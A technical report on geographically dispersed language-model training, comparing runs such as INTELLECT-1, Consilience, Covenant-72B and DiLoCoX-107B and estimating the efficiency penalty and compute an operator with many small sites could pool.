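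The operator gets a model somewhat behind the best closed ones, by a margin that changes with every release. Whether the operator's own post-training could close that margin depends on what the open model can already do. Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to learn from, so if all 16 attempts at a task fail, there is nothing to reinforce. When Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on an unfiltered set of maths problems, its rewards barely rose. They rose significantly once the team removed the problems the model almost never solved and those it solved more than half the time.

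Within those limits, post-training can improve a model considerably. INTELLECT-3 scored 6 to 8 points higher in maths and programming than GLM-4.5-Air, Z.ai's own post-trained version of the same base model. On GPQA Diamond, which depends more on knowledge, it scored only 1 point higher. The Reliquary model also improved least on GPQA Diamond, by 3 points. But its training also enabled it to solve tasks that it had previously failed on every try. In an evaluation partway through the run, the share of command-line tasks that it solved at least once in four tries had risen from 37% to 81%.

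An operator who wants a model with a particular skill, and can score attempts at it automatically, might do well with an open-weight model and a modest amount of computing. The starting model would probably be a serious limit for an operator who wants to match the best closed models overall.

The main objection is that leading companies now use a lot of compute for post-training. MAI-Thinking-1 used 4,864 chips, about ten times as many as INTELLECT-3 used for reinforcement learning. INTELLECT-3's benchmark scores were still rising when training stopped, so more compute could have raised them further. A company with ten times the chips can improve the same base model further, and it may also have a better base model.

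This is a strong objection to the idea that post-training can reach the frontier with little compute. It is a weaker objection to dispersal, because most of the added work is easy to spread across sites. If an operator copied Microsoft's division of labour, 84% of its chips could generate attempts at any number of sites. The other 768 chips would be harder to place, because they would need either one fairly large site or a way to train together over slow links. Jaghouar and colleagues suggest DiLoCo for such training but leave open whether it would work for reasoning models.

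## What dispersed training runs have produced since 2024

INTELLECT-2 and similar projects started from models that someone else had pretrained in one place. Pretraining a model across sites is harder, and few groups have tried it with ten billion parameters or more. Between late 2024 and March 2026, the compute used in the largest such run rose from 6 × 10²² to about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The best of these models performs almost as well as one that Meta trained in the ordinary way in 2023.

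### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens over 42 days in October and November 2024. The run began on four servers and grew to 14, each with eight H100 chips, according to *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024). The servers were in up to eight data centres across North America, Europe and Asia, with connections of 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second. Thirty companies and individuals lent machines.

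The team used DiLoCo with cautious settings, synchronizing the replicas every 100 steps instead of every 500. The replicas sent their pseudo-gradients as 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. Together, these settings reduced traffic 400-fold compared with exchanging 32-bit numbers at every step. Computing 100 steps took about 38 minutes. The median exchange took 103 seconds when all the servers were in the United States, 382 seconds when some were in Europe, and 469 seconds when some were also in Asia. The chips therefore spent 96%, 86% and 83% of their time computing, respectively.

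INTELLECT-1's chips ran at 43% of peak speed without any communication, 41% when training within the United States and 36% when training worldwide. Meta reached 38–43% when it trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, according to the survey *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025). INTELLECT-1's chips were therefore nearly as productive as Meta's, but the largest Llama 3 model took about 600 times as much compute as INTELLECT-1.

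Much of the engineering dealt with unreliable connections. A fast link could become slow for no apparent reason, so the software kept measuring the speeds between servers and rearranged the ring to make its slowest link as fast as possible. Some worldwide exchanges still took twice as long as the median.

New servers joined every few days, and the others paused for 30 to 60 minutes while each new one downloaded the current model. Losing one server usually did not disrupt training, but when four of twelve dropped out at once, training became less stable and the team went back to a saved copy of the model.

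The closest comparisons for INTELLECT-1's quality are Meta's first Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Jaghouar and colleagues list both as trained on 1 trillion tokens, which puts their training compute at 4.2 × 10²² and 7.8 × 10²² FLOP, one below INTELLECT-1's and one above. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many school and university subjects, INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5, compared with 35.1 for the smaller Llama and 46.9 for the larger. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, it scored 72.3, compared with 78.2 for the smaller Llama and 81.1 for the larger.

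That is a slightly disappointing result for the compute, especially since INTELLECT-1 had access to newer collections of filtered web text. But the models differ in too many ways to attribute this to dispersed training. Epoch AI found a closer match in Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small programming model from the same period that used a similar amount of compute and has about the same overall capability score.

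Post-training raised INTELLECT-1's MMLU score to 49.9. The team used outputs from Llama 3.1 405B for this stage, so some of the improvement came from a model trained in one place.

### Nous Research's runs

Nous Research's first large test of DisTrO was training a 15-billion-parameter model in late 2024. OAK Research's second-hand account, *Nous Research and Psyche, the open-source, decentralized AI revolution*, reports that an early DisTrO run, probably this one, completed more than 11,000 steps and stayed stable as machines joined. The step count alone doesn't show how much text the model processed or how good it was.

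Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* announced the company's next run, which was to train Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, on 20 trillion tokens. That would have taken 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 80 times as much as INTELLECT-1. The run took place on Psyche, a network that coordinates contributors through a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. In this first phase, only approved participants could join.

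Psyche uses the DeMo optimizer with two changes. Machines begin each training step while their results from the previous one are still being sent, so they spend less time waiting. They also send only the sign of each selected component, not its size. Nous Research found that the sizes added practically no useful information, and omitting them cut the messages to less than a third of their previous size.

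Nous seems to have stopped the run long before it reached its target. The version of Consilience that Lidin and colleagues tested had trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, 6% of the plan, using about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The Psyche Foundation's model list shows the last update to a 40-billion-parameter version in August 2025, followed by a series of 4-billion-parameter models. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* treats Consilience as a past milestone and says the company was moving on to small experiments to help find a better training recipe. Lidin and colleagues still called the run ongoing in March 2026, but this was probably out of date.

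Consilience did worse than INTELLECT-1 on all seven benchmarks in Lidin and colleagues' comparison, despite using almost five times as much compute. Its MMLU score was 24.2, about what random guessing would achieve. This may be partly because Nous deliberately chose broad data over text that raises benchmark scores. Models also tend to improve sharply when developers lower the learning rate near the end of training, and a run that stops 6% of the way through probably never reaches that stage. Without a comparison run at a single site, researchers can't tell how much DisTrO itself affected the results.

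Nous Research has since used Psyche for post-training as well. *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that the company trained the model twice, once by conventional methods and once on 24 Psyche nodes. The Psyche run was stable and averaged 144,000 tokens per second.

### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI released in March 2026, came from the largest dispersed pretraining run so far by compute. The model has 72.7 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with at least eight B200s, Nvidia chips one generation newer than the H100, could join. A server with eight B200s has about 1.5 terabytes of memory, enough for a full replica of the model, so the sites didn't need to split it among themselves.

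Lidin and colleagues count at least 70 participants over the whole run. On average, 24 participants submitted updates in each round and the system used about 17 of those updates, never more than 20. Because of the surplus, another participant could immediately replace one who dropped out.

Participants earned cryptocurrency for their work, which gave them a reason to cheat. A program called Gauntlet therefore measured how much each participant's update improved the model's predictions, both on text assigned to that participant and on other text. A participant whose update helped more on the other text had probably copied someone else's update or skipped the assigned work, and received a negative score. The system also scaled down unusually large updates so that no participant could dominate the average.

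In each round, the replicas had 20 minutes for 30 inner steps and then exchanged compressed pseudo-gradients using SparseLoCo. The exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the servers spent 94.5% of each round in the computing phase. INTELLECT-1 had needed several minutes to synchronize a model one-seventh the size.

The link speeds in the paper are too low for these times. Lidin and colleagues assume at most 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. At their compression ratio, each update is about 2 GB, so the upload alone would take 145 seconds. Downloading the updates of 19 other participants would take another 10 minutes, and the chips would compute only about 60% of the time. The limits may have applied to each of a server's eight chips, or the researchers may have meant megabytes. Either way, the servers would have downloaded at about 4 gigabits per second, and the reported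 times would be roughly right. The 94.5% figure therefore probably depends on good data-centre connections, and an operator with slower links shouldn't expect to match it.

Each server processed about 11.8 million tokens in 20 minutes, roughly 24% of what eight B200s could do at peak speed. The 94.5% figure does not measure this use of the chips' capacity. INTELLECT-1 reached 36–41% of its chips' peak speed. Some of the difference may come from the fixed time window. According to Templar's *checkpoint one*, a progress report on the run, the team set the window to suit its standard software and shortened it when participants became faster. Before that change, faster machines may have finished early and waited.

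When fewer participants joined than planned, the organisers held the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps to give the model time to reach its token target. Later the loss stopped improving, so they reduced the size of the outer steps by about a third.

Lidin and colleagues compare the finished Covenant-72B with two models that other groups trained in single clusters. K2, from the open research project LLM360, has 65 billion parameters and used about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than Covenant-72B. Meta's Llama 2 70B used about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Covenant-72B averaged 69.6 over seven benchmarks, compared with 69.3 for K2 and 71.3 for Llama 2. It scored slightly higher than both on MMLU, with 67.1 compared with 65.5 and 65.6, but lower than both on HellaSwag.

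The close match with K2 is the best evidence so far that a dispersed run can produce a good large model for its compute. But Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled, because the models differ in their data and training recipes. Covenant-72B scored 62.5 on MMLU before a final training stage on 14 billion tokens of higher-quality text, including instructions, code and maths, and its lead came entirely from that stage. Good data could therefore have offset a moderate loss of efficiency from dispersed training.

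Both comparison models were also old by 2026. Llama 3 70B, which is about the same size as Covenant-72B and came out in 2024, was trained with 13 times as much compute. Much smaller models from 2026 are better at some tasks. The 9-billion-parameter model that the Reliquary project started from already solved 73% of the AIME 2025 competition problems, while Covenant-72B's chat version solved only 26% of MATH, whose problems are mostly easier. Covenant AI left reasoning examples out of the fine-tuning data, so more post-training could probably close part of this gap.

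### DiLoCoX-107B and the claim to a record

The week that Covenant-72B received wide attention, the blockchain company 0G Labs (2026) issued a press release claiming it had already trained a larger model, DiLoCoX-107B. The model has 107 billion parameters, 48% more than Covenant-72B. 0G Labs called it the largest decentralized AI model on record and said the company had trained it on nodes with ordinary internet connections.

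The technical paper does not support this claim. In *DiLoCoX*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used 160 A800 chips in 20 servers, with software limiting the traffic between replicas to 1 gigabit per second to imitate a slow network. The paper does not indicate that the servers were in different places. The limit seems to have applied only to the exchange of pseudo-gradients, so activations probably passed between the parts of the model at full speed.

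The training was also short, lasting 4,000 steps on WikiText-103, a collection of roughly 100 million words from Wikipedia. The system processed 3,728 tokens per second, about 5% of the chips' peak speed. At that rate, one pass through the collection takes about 8 hours, and a trillion tokens would take more than 8 years. Even a month of training would have used only a tenth of INTELLECT-1's compute.

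DiLoCoX finished with a loss of 4.20, compared with 3.90 for ordinary training. This is a perplexity of 67 instead of 49, a difference Qi and colleagues call negligible. Both values are far too high for a useful language model. The paper's 357-fold speedup is relative to ordinary training over the same artificially slow network, which no data centre would use for training. Ordinary training processed about 10 tokens per second on that network.

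The test showed that DiLoCo can work with pipeline parallelism on a model too large for a single server. The replicas exchanged pseudo-gradients about every 125 steps and continued training during each exchange. If these exchanges had not been compressed, the loss would have been 4.02, so compression caused more than half of the gap in loss between this run and ordinary training.

0G Labs also calls the paper peer-reviewed, but points only to a preprint server, which doesn't peer-review papers. In the same release, it announced that it had begun retraining the model publicly and promised to publish the weights, saved copies and training records. If the company completes this run across sites that really are far apart, it could fairly claim the record for model size. To match Covenant-72B's compute, it would have to train on about 750 billion tokens.

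### Who took part and how good the models are

The table compares the main runs. It includes the Pluralis run that Avraham and colleagues describe, which split its model among volunteers' machines.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Sites or contributors | Link speed | Open to anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Oct–Nov 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 30 contributors, up to 14 servers at once | 0.5–4 Gb/s | No |
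| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion (20 trillion planned) | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved contributors, number unclear | Unclear | No |
| DiLoCoX-107B | 2025 | 107 billion | Unclear (4,000 steps) | About 2 × 10²⁰ per day | 20 servers, distance simulated | 1 Gb/s, simulated | No |
| Covenant-72B | 2025–26 | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70 contributors, about 17 at once | 0.5 Gb/s stated, probably about 4 | Yes |
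| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 machines, about 60 at once | At least 0.2 Gb/s | Yes |

Only Pluralis relied mainly on consumer graphics cards. Contributors to INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B supplied servers with eight data-centre chips each and connections that were very good by household standards. Both runs used networks of one or two dozen powerful servers, rather than the thousands of home computers people often imagine.

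A hidden operator with several modest sites would probably have similar chips, but might have hundreds at each site instead of eight. None of the runs in the table joined sites that large, except possibly Google's four-region run. Larger sites could hold larger models, but would have less computing time during which to run each exchange in the background.

All the large runs were public. Prime Intellect and Nous showed their progress on public dashboards, and Covenant AI's participants appeared on a blockchain. These developers wanted attention and contributors, so their runs offer little evidence about whether an operator could keep such a run secret.

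Covenant-72B is about as good as models from centralized runs with the same compute. INTELLECT-1 is slightly worse than such models, and Consilience does not match them. For both Covenant-72B and INTELLECT-1, the differences in data and recipes are large enough to hide a penalty from dispersal of tens of percent. Only experiments that change the dispersal alone can measure that penalty.

### Growth and the gap to the frontier

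In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest dispersed runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. Compute for the largest training runs overall was growing about fivefold a year. Dispersed runs still used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. If both trends continued, dispersed training would catch up in about five and a half years.

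Recent runs have fallen behind that trend. From INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, the compute used by the largest run grew eightfold in about 16 months, or roughly five times a year. At 20 times a year, it would have grown more than fiftyfold. Covenant-72B used only 1.7 times as much compute as Consilience had by August 2025, and the Pluralis run that followed was smaller than INTELLECT-1. This estimate rests on only a few runs, and one well-funded project could change it. But at five times a year, dispersed training would grow only as fast as frontier training and would not catch up.

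The compute gap between dispersed training runs and the largest runs has probably widened since Epoch's estimate. Covenant-72B used about a thousandth as much compute as Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. If the largest runs have continued to grow fivefold each year, those of October 2026 use about seven times as much compute as Grok 4, and the gap is now several thousandfold. This is an extrapolation, because leading companies rarely publish their training compute.

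The gap in computing speed is similar. Epoch put the effective speed of Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B, at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times less than a frontier data centre. But the run took about 6,190 rounds of at least 21 minutes each, or roughly 91 days, which implies only 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Epoch's number is close to the theoretical peak of 25 such servers in 8-bit arithmetic, so it may not reflect the speed they reached. At the lower speed, the gap is about 5,000-fold. About 150 H100s in one data centre, at 40% utilization, could have trained Covenant-72B in the same three months.

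Epoch thinks that the difficulty of recruiting enough machines will limit these networks more than bandwidth will. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at its peak speed, roughly 40 times Covenant-72B's total. The Bitcoin network is a more optimistic comparison. Its equipment is worth about $30 billion, which would pay for a data centre capable of a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. From these examples, Epoch concludes that dispersed training could grow another 30 to 3,000 times, but it doesn't expect such training to reach the frontier this decade.

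Both examples depend on attracting many people, through goodwill or payment, so they are a poor guide to how much compute a hidden operator could gather. Such an operator could use the same training methods, which Prime Intellect and Nous have published as open-source software, but would have to obtain all the chips itself.

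## How much efficiency is lost by spreading a run out

Covenant-72B and K2 differ in too many ways for us to tell from their scores how much compute is wasted by spreading a run out. Experiments that train the same model on the same text with one replica and then with several give a clearer answer. The waste is close to zero with two replicas at 10 billion parameters, but a model of 2.4 billion parameters needed about 25% more compute with eight replicas than with one. Nobody has measured the waste for hundreds of sites on a model of useful size, and results from small models suggest it could be severe.

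### Idle chips, drift and compression

A dispersed run loses efficiency in three ways. Chips sit idle while data travels between sites. Replicas drift apart between exchanges, so averaging them loses part of what each one learned. Compression removes or delays some of the information the replicas send.

Idle time reduces the amount of arithmetic the chips do, while drift and compression reduce how much the model learns from that arithmetic. The efficiency penalty covers drift and compression. It is the number of times more compute a dispersed run needs than a run in one place to reach the same quality. Idle time goes into utilization instead, so that it doesn't count twice:

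effective compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time ÷ penalty

Effective compute is the size of the single-site run that would produce an equally good model. Utilization here means the average share of peak speed over the whole run, including time spent waiting.

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, for 100 days. The chips compute 95% of the time, at 40% of peak speed, so utilization is 38% and they perform 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. If the penalty is 1.5, the model is only as good as one from a single-site run of 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The operator might do better by synchronizing more often. If the chips then computed only 75% of the time but the penalty fell to 1.1, effective compute would rise to 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

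### Why 95% utilization can hide a large penalty

Reports on dispersed runs usually give the share of time the chips spend computing, often around 95%. This figure doesn't measure the effects of drift or compression. Sites that never exchanged anything would reach 100%, but each would end up with the model it could have trained alone. The figure also doesn't measure how fast the chips work while they compute. Covenant-72B's servers computed 94.5% of the time but used only about a quarter of their peak speed.

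Simulations of utilization also leave out the model's loss. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, calculated how fast a link must be for chips to compute 95% of the time. For a 10-billion-parameter model that takes 0.8 seconds per step, ordinary data parallelism needs 222 gigabits per second. DiLoCo needs 23 if the replicas synchronize every 100 steps and 9 if they synchronize every 300. But in the same researchers' training runs, loss rose as the interval grew.

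Batch size involves a similar trade-off. Koneputugodage and colleagues went from eight replicas to 16 in two tests. They halved each replica's batch in the first and kept it the same in the second, which doubled the total batch. The chips were much busier in the second test because each replica had more work to do between exchanges, but perplexity was somewhat worse.

Methods that let chips keep working while updates are in transit can perform well with a few replicas but poorly with many. *LACCO* (2026) compares several of them on a 134-million-parameter model. In one, Eager DiLoCo, each replica applies its own latest update immediately, before the other replicas' updates arrive. With two replicas, its loss was 2.946, close to ordinary DiLoCo's 2.941. With 16, its loss was 3.445, compared with 3.143 for ordinary DiLoCo, because each replica's own update now approximated the average poorly.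 The method that *LACCO* proposes also avoids waiting but has all replicas apply the same update, and its loss stayed within 1% of ordinary DiLoCo's.

### What the scaling-law experiments measured

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to small training runs, that predicts the results of larger ones. To find such laws for DiLoCo, Charles and colleagues at Google trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, both with ordinary data parallelism and with DiLoCo using one, two, four and eight replicas. They trained each model on 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the DiLoCo replicas synchronized every 30 steps.

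For each combination, the team searched for the best learning rate and batch size, and for DiLoCo also the best outer learning rate. They widened the search until the best setting was no longer at the edge of the range. This tuning makes the comparison fairer than most earlier ones, including the early DeMo tests, which used an untuned baseline. The team then used the fitted laws to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, which they trained with up to four replicas.

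The differences in loss look tiny, but loss falls so slowly with compute that they matter. For ordinary training, the fitted law is

loss = 18.129 × N^(−0.0953)

where N is the number of parameters. Because compute grows with N² when the text grows along with the model, loss falls roughly in proportion to compute^(−0.048). Inverting this gives a way to turn losses into penalties:

penalty ≈ (loss of dispersed run ÷ loss of ordinary run)^21

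So a run whose loss is 1% higher would need about 23% more compute to make up the difference. The table applies this conversion to the losses that Charles and colleagues report. A penalty below 1 means the dispersed run did better than ordinary training.

| Parameters | Two replicas: loss, penalty | Four replicas: loss, penalty | Eight replicas: loss, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | +0.5%, 1.10 | +1.5%, 1.35 | +3.1%, 1.90 |
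| 550 million | +0.2%, 1.03 | +0.7%, 1.17 | +1.7%, 1.42 |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1%, 0.97 | +0.3%, 1.06 | +1.1%, 1.25 |
| 10 billion | −0.2%, 0.96 | +0.3%, 1.06 | Not tested |

More replicas always cost more at the small sizes, and the cost shrinks as models grow. The fitted laws express this with a higher starting constant and a steeper decline:

| Method | Fitted loss |
|---|---|
| DiLoCo, one replica | 18.363 × N^(−0.0961) |
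| DiLoCo, two replicas | 18.768 × N^(−0.0969) |
| DiLoCo, four replicas | 19.762 × N^(−0.0992) |
| DiLoCo, eight replicas | 21.051 × N^(−0.1018) |

Taken literally, these laws imply that training with two replicas overtakes ordinary training at about 2.5 billion parameters, with four replicas at about 4 billion, and with eight at about 10 billion.

The larger runs only partly confirm this. Two replicas beat ordinary training at 4 and 10 billion parameters, but four replicas did not. At 10 billion parameters, the laws predicted that the loss with four replicas would be 0.4% lower than in ordinary training, but it was 0.3% higher. The gap for four replicas was about 0.3% at 2.4, 4 and 10 billion parameters, so it may have stopped shrinking.

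Imperfect settings could also explain this, since the team didn't tune the two largest models. At 10 billion parameters, DiLoCo with one replica reached a loss of 2.103 with settings from one fit and 2.086 with settings from another. That difference is four times the lead of two replicas over ordinary training. The laws aren't precise enough to settle the matter either. When the team fitted them without the 2.4-billion-parameter runs, the predictions for those runs were off by about 1.2% on average, more than any of the gaps at that size.

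Eight replicas have been tested on larger models once, in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. The paper reports that they matched ordinary training on benchmarks at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, and performed comparably on two mixture-of-experts models. This is encouraging, but benchmark averages are less sensitive than loss. They might not reveal a 1% higher loss, which would still mean a penalty of more than 1.2.

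### The gain with one replica

DiLoCo with a single replica had a 0.1% to 0.4% lower loss than ordinary training at every model size the team tuned, though it saves no communication between sites because there is nothing to average. At 2.4 billion parameters, the gain is worth about 8% of the compute. The likely reason for the gain is the outer step, which adds momentum every 30 steps and works like the older Lookahead optimizer.

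An operator with one large data centre could use the same trick. Against that baseline, eight replicas at 2.4 billion parameters have a penalty of about 1.36 instead of 1.25, and two replicas go from a small gain to a penalty of about 1.06. At 10 billion parameters, using two replicas instead of one made no measurable difference to the loss. Claims that dispersed training beats ordinary training usually depend on a baseline that doesn't use the trick.

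### Larger batches and rarer exchanges

DiLoCo also handles large batches better than ordinary training does. When Charles and colleagues doubled or quadrupled the batch, ordinary training soon gave worse results, while DiLoCo's results changed little. From fitted curves, they estimated that at 10 billion parameters the best total batch for DiLoCo with two replicas is about three times the best batch for ordinary training. Training on the same amount of text would then take a third as many steps, so an operator with enough chips could finish sooner. In the researchers' idealized timings, DiLoCo was faster in almost all settings, even when a link of 400 gigabits per second connected the data centres.

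The penalty therefore depends on how quickly the operator needs the run to finish. The table compares each method at its own best batch size. At large batches, DiLoCo with two or four replicas did better than ordinary training, and at still larger batches so did DiLoCo with eight. An operator who needs large batches anyway, to keep thousands of chips busy, loses less by spreading the run out than the table suggests.

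Synchronizing less often, by contrast, increases the penalty. The penalties in the table are for exchanges every 30 steps, and INTELLECT-1 synchronized every 100. Charles and colleagues tried intervals of up to 300 steps and found that loss rose with the interval, though less in larger models. That supports Douillard and colleagues' expectation that large models tolerate long separation better, although Koneputugodage and colleagues found the opposite in short runs. Charles and colleagues didn't test the 500 or 1,000 steps that a very slow link might require.

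Training on 4 or 16 times as much text as usual didn't meaningfully change the penalty from dispersal, at least with up to four replicas. An operator who has to overtrain a small model because its sites lack the memory for a larger one therefore shouldn't expect a much larger penalty.

### Epoch's extrapolation to 10,000 sites

From these results, Epoch AI concludes that going from one replica to eight is like losing a factor of 1.5 in training compute. Extending this to more replicas requires an assumption about the shape of the curve. If every doubling multiplies the penalty by the same amount, the curve is a power law:

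penalty = M^0.195

where M is the number of replicas. This gives 1.5 at eight replicas, 1.6 at 10, 2.5 at 100 and 6 at 10,000. Epoch gives the last figure and says that it is what the data "naively" suggest.

Charles and colleagues fitted a joint law that offers some support:

loss = 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × M^0.0116

To keep the loss constant as the number of replicas, M, grows, compute must grow in proportion to M^0.24. That implies a run needs 1.6 times as much compute with eight replicas as with one, 3 times as much with 100 and about 9 times as much with 10,000. This penalty is somewhat worse than on Epoch's curve but similar in kind.

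The joint law has a serious flaw, though. Its penalty for eight replicas is the same whatever the size of the model, which contradicts the finding that the penalty shrinks as models grow. Charles and colleagues tested it against three other formulas by predicting the 2.4-billion-parameter losses from smaller runs, and it came last. The winner has the form

loss = A × N^(α + β × M) + C

with M in the exponent. If β is positive, the loss above the floor C grows exponentially with the number of replicas, and a run with thousands of them would be hopeless. The researchers leave the right formula as an open question. Data for one, two, four and eight replicas can hardly answer it, because 10,000 is 1,250 times the largest number they tried.

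### Tests with more than eight replicas

A few experiments have used more than eight replicas, and on small models the penalty grew faster than Epoch's curve. In the *LACCO* tests with ordinary DiLoCo, going from two replicas to four raised the loss by 0.7%, from four to eight by 2.3%, and from eight to 16 by 3.8%. Under a power law, each doubling would raise it by the same percentage. The tests probably exaggerate the penalty, because they kept the total batch size and all other settings the same, while Charles and colleagues found that more replicas work best with larger batches and a higher outer learning rate.

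*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* tested DiLoCo with up to 128 replicas of a 178-million-parameter model. At 128 replicas, the loss was about 16% higher than in ordinary training. A variant called IsoLoCo, which evens out the strength of the merged update in different directions, reduced the gap to 9.7%.

By the same rough conversion, those losses mean a penalty of about 25 for DiLoCo and 7 for IsoLoCo, compared with 2.6 on Epoch's curve. The extrapolation is therefore far too optimistic for a model this small, and 128 replicas is still only about an eightieth of 10,000. Douillard and colleagues' original test also suggested that the extrapolation is too optimistic, since going from eight replicas to 64 barely improved the model.

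Researchers have a fairly good idea of why this happens. If the total batch stays the same size, each of 100 replicas processes only 1% of it at every step. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) traces much of the lost efficiency to AdamW, which divides each correction by a running estimate of its usual size. That estimate is noisy when the batch is small, and each replica computes its own.

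The replicas also rescale their corrections before averaging them, which gives a different result from averaging first. Suppose two replicas compute gradients of 3 and −1 for the same parameter, and the optimizer keeps only the sign, a crude version of what AdamW does. Ordinary training averages the gradients to 1 and takes a full step. Separate replicas take full steps in opposite directions, which average to zero.

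Drift adds noise even without AdamW. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) analyses a simplified DiLoCo in which both optimizers are plain SGD. With the same total batch and learning rates, several replicas produce more noise than one. In this analysis, adding replicas always helps if each new one adds a full-sized batch to the total. In practice, this gain stops once the total batch exceeds the critical batch size.

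Larger models might tolerate many more replicas than these tests suggest. They can use larger batches, which gives each replica a larger share, and the penalty for using eight replicas fell steadily as models grew to 2.4 billion parameters. Better optimizers also help. With MuLoCo, 16 replicas of a 15-billion-parameter model did nearly as well as one. That result is a much better guide to a serious run than tests of 128 replicas of a tiny model, but it is little evidence of how training would go across hundreds of sites.

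For 10 to 20 sites, Epoch's curve gives a penalty of 1.6 to 1.8. Researchers have tested close to this many replicas, and most of the evidence from larger models suggests a lower penalty. So 1.5 to 2 looks like a reasonable, slightly cautious assumption for a well-tuned run that synchronizes fairly often. There is almost no evidence for or against the penalty of 6 for 10,000 sites.

This range leaves out compression, which can have almost no effect or outweigh every other source of lost efficiency. Four-bit pseudo-gradients caused no measurable harm in the Streaming DiLoCo tests. But when Sarfi and colleagues sent only 0.78% of entries every 100 steps, the loss rose from 2.69 to 3.09, which converts to a penalty of around 18. An operator whose links required such settings would waste most of its chips' work, even if it kept them busy.

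### Two large sites and a hundred small ones

Core Automation, a developer founded in 2026 by the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, reported in November 2026 that it had trained a model of about 32 billion parameters across two sites some 9,000 miles apart. It said the result was slightly better than that of standard training with equal compute.

Light takes about 72 milliseconds to travel 9,000 miles through fibre, and that delay hardly matters if the sites exchange data only after many training steps, so distance is not the hard part. The company has a commercial interest in the result. Axios (2026) reported in August that the company was looking to raise up to $500 million.

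Still, the result is quite believable, because the DiLoCo scaling laws predict that at 32 billion parameters, training with two replicas gives a loss about 0.4% lower than ordinary training. Epoch's curve gives a penalty of 1.14 for two replicas. Core Automation's result is better than that, as were the two-replica runs at 4 and 10 billion parameters. This is encouraging for an operator with two big sites, but it can't test the extrapolation to 100 or 10,000 replicas, where the curve's predictions matter most.

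Two sites are an easy case for several reasons. Each processes half of the batch at every step, so its gradients are much less noisy than those of a site that processes 1% of it. When the two replicas average their parameters, each contributes half of the result and has to adjust to only one other. Each site is also large enough to hold a big model without splitting it.

The network is also simpler with two sites, because they need only one good link, and an operator that can afford two large data centres can usually afford that. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* describes how Cisco and Marvell are developing routers, switching chips and optical equipment to connect large clusters at different sites. A hundred small sites on ordinary connections have a hundred links that can fail, and an exact average has to wait for the slowest of them. With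 DeMo or SparseLoCo, each site must also receive the selected entries from up to 99 others.

An operator can reduce this penalty by grouping sites that are close together and have fast links between them, so that each group trains one replica jointly with ordinary data parallelism. The penalty then depends on the number of groups, so 20 sites in four well-connected groups would have the drift of four replicas. However, each group needs fast private links, which small, separate sites usually lack.

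### Slow and failing sites

The more sites a run uses, the more often at least one of them is offline. If each site is online 99% of the time, independently of the others, two sites are both online 98% of the time, but a hundred sites are all online only 37% of the time. A run that stops whenever a site is offline would therefore lose most of its computing time.

Carrying on without the missing sites loses much less efficiency. When Douillard and colleagues made replicas miss half of all exchanges at random, perplexity rose by 2.1%, equivalent to a penalty of about 1.2. This was a harsh test, since a site that is online 99% of the time would miss far fewer exchanges.

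Slow sites are harder to handle because they are slow in every round. If one site takes twice as long as the others and they wait for it, their chips sit idle half the time. The operator can give the slow site fewer steps per round, or let the others proceed without it and lose some of its work. In Google's test, Decoupled DiLoCo used a grace window, a brief wait for stragglers, which avoided most of the idle time and most of the lost work.

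## How much training compute small sites could pool

In 100 days, ten sites with 100 H100s each could match a single-site training run of about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is enough to pretrain a large model by 2024 standards, but less than 0.5% of the compute xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025.

Adapting a model that someone else has released takes the least compute. The Reliquary run, which greatly improved a 9-billion-parameter model, needed about 8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for its updates. A single site with 100 H100s can perform 400 times that in 100 days, which leaves plenty of compute for generating the attempts. An operator who only wants to adapt a model therefore hardly needs several sites. Pretraining a capable but dated model takes at least a thousand times as much compute as the Reliquary updates. Matching the best current models takes far more, and the amount rises every year.

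### A ladder of training runs

Epoch AI keeps a list of models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, which had 33 entries around mid-2025. The table draws on that list and adds two smaller models that Epoch used to check its methods. The table also includes Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
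| DeepSeek-V2 | 2024 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | Known |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2024 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | Known |
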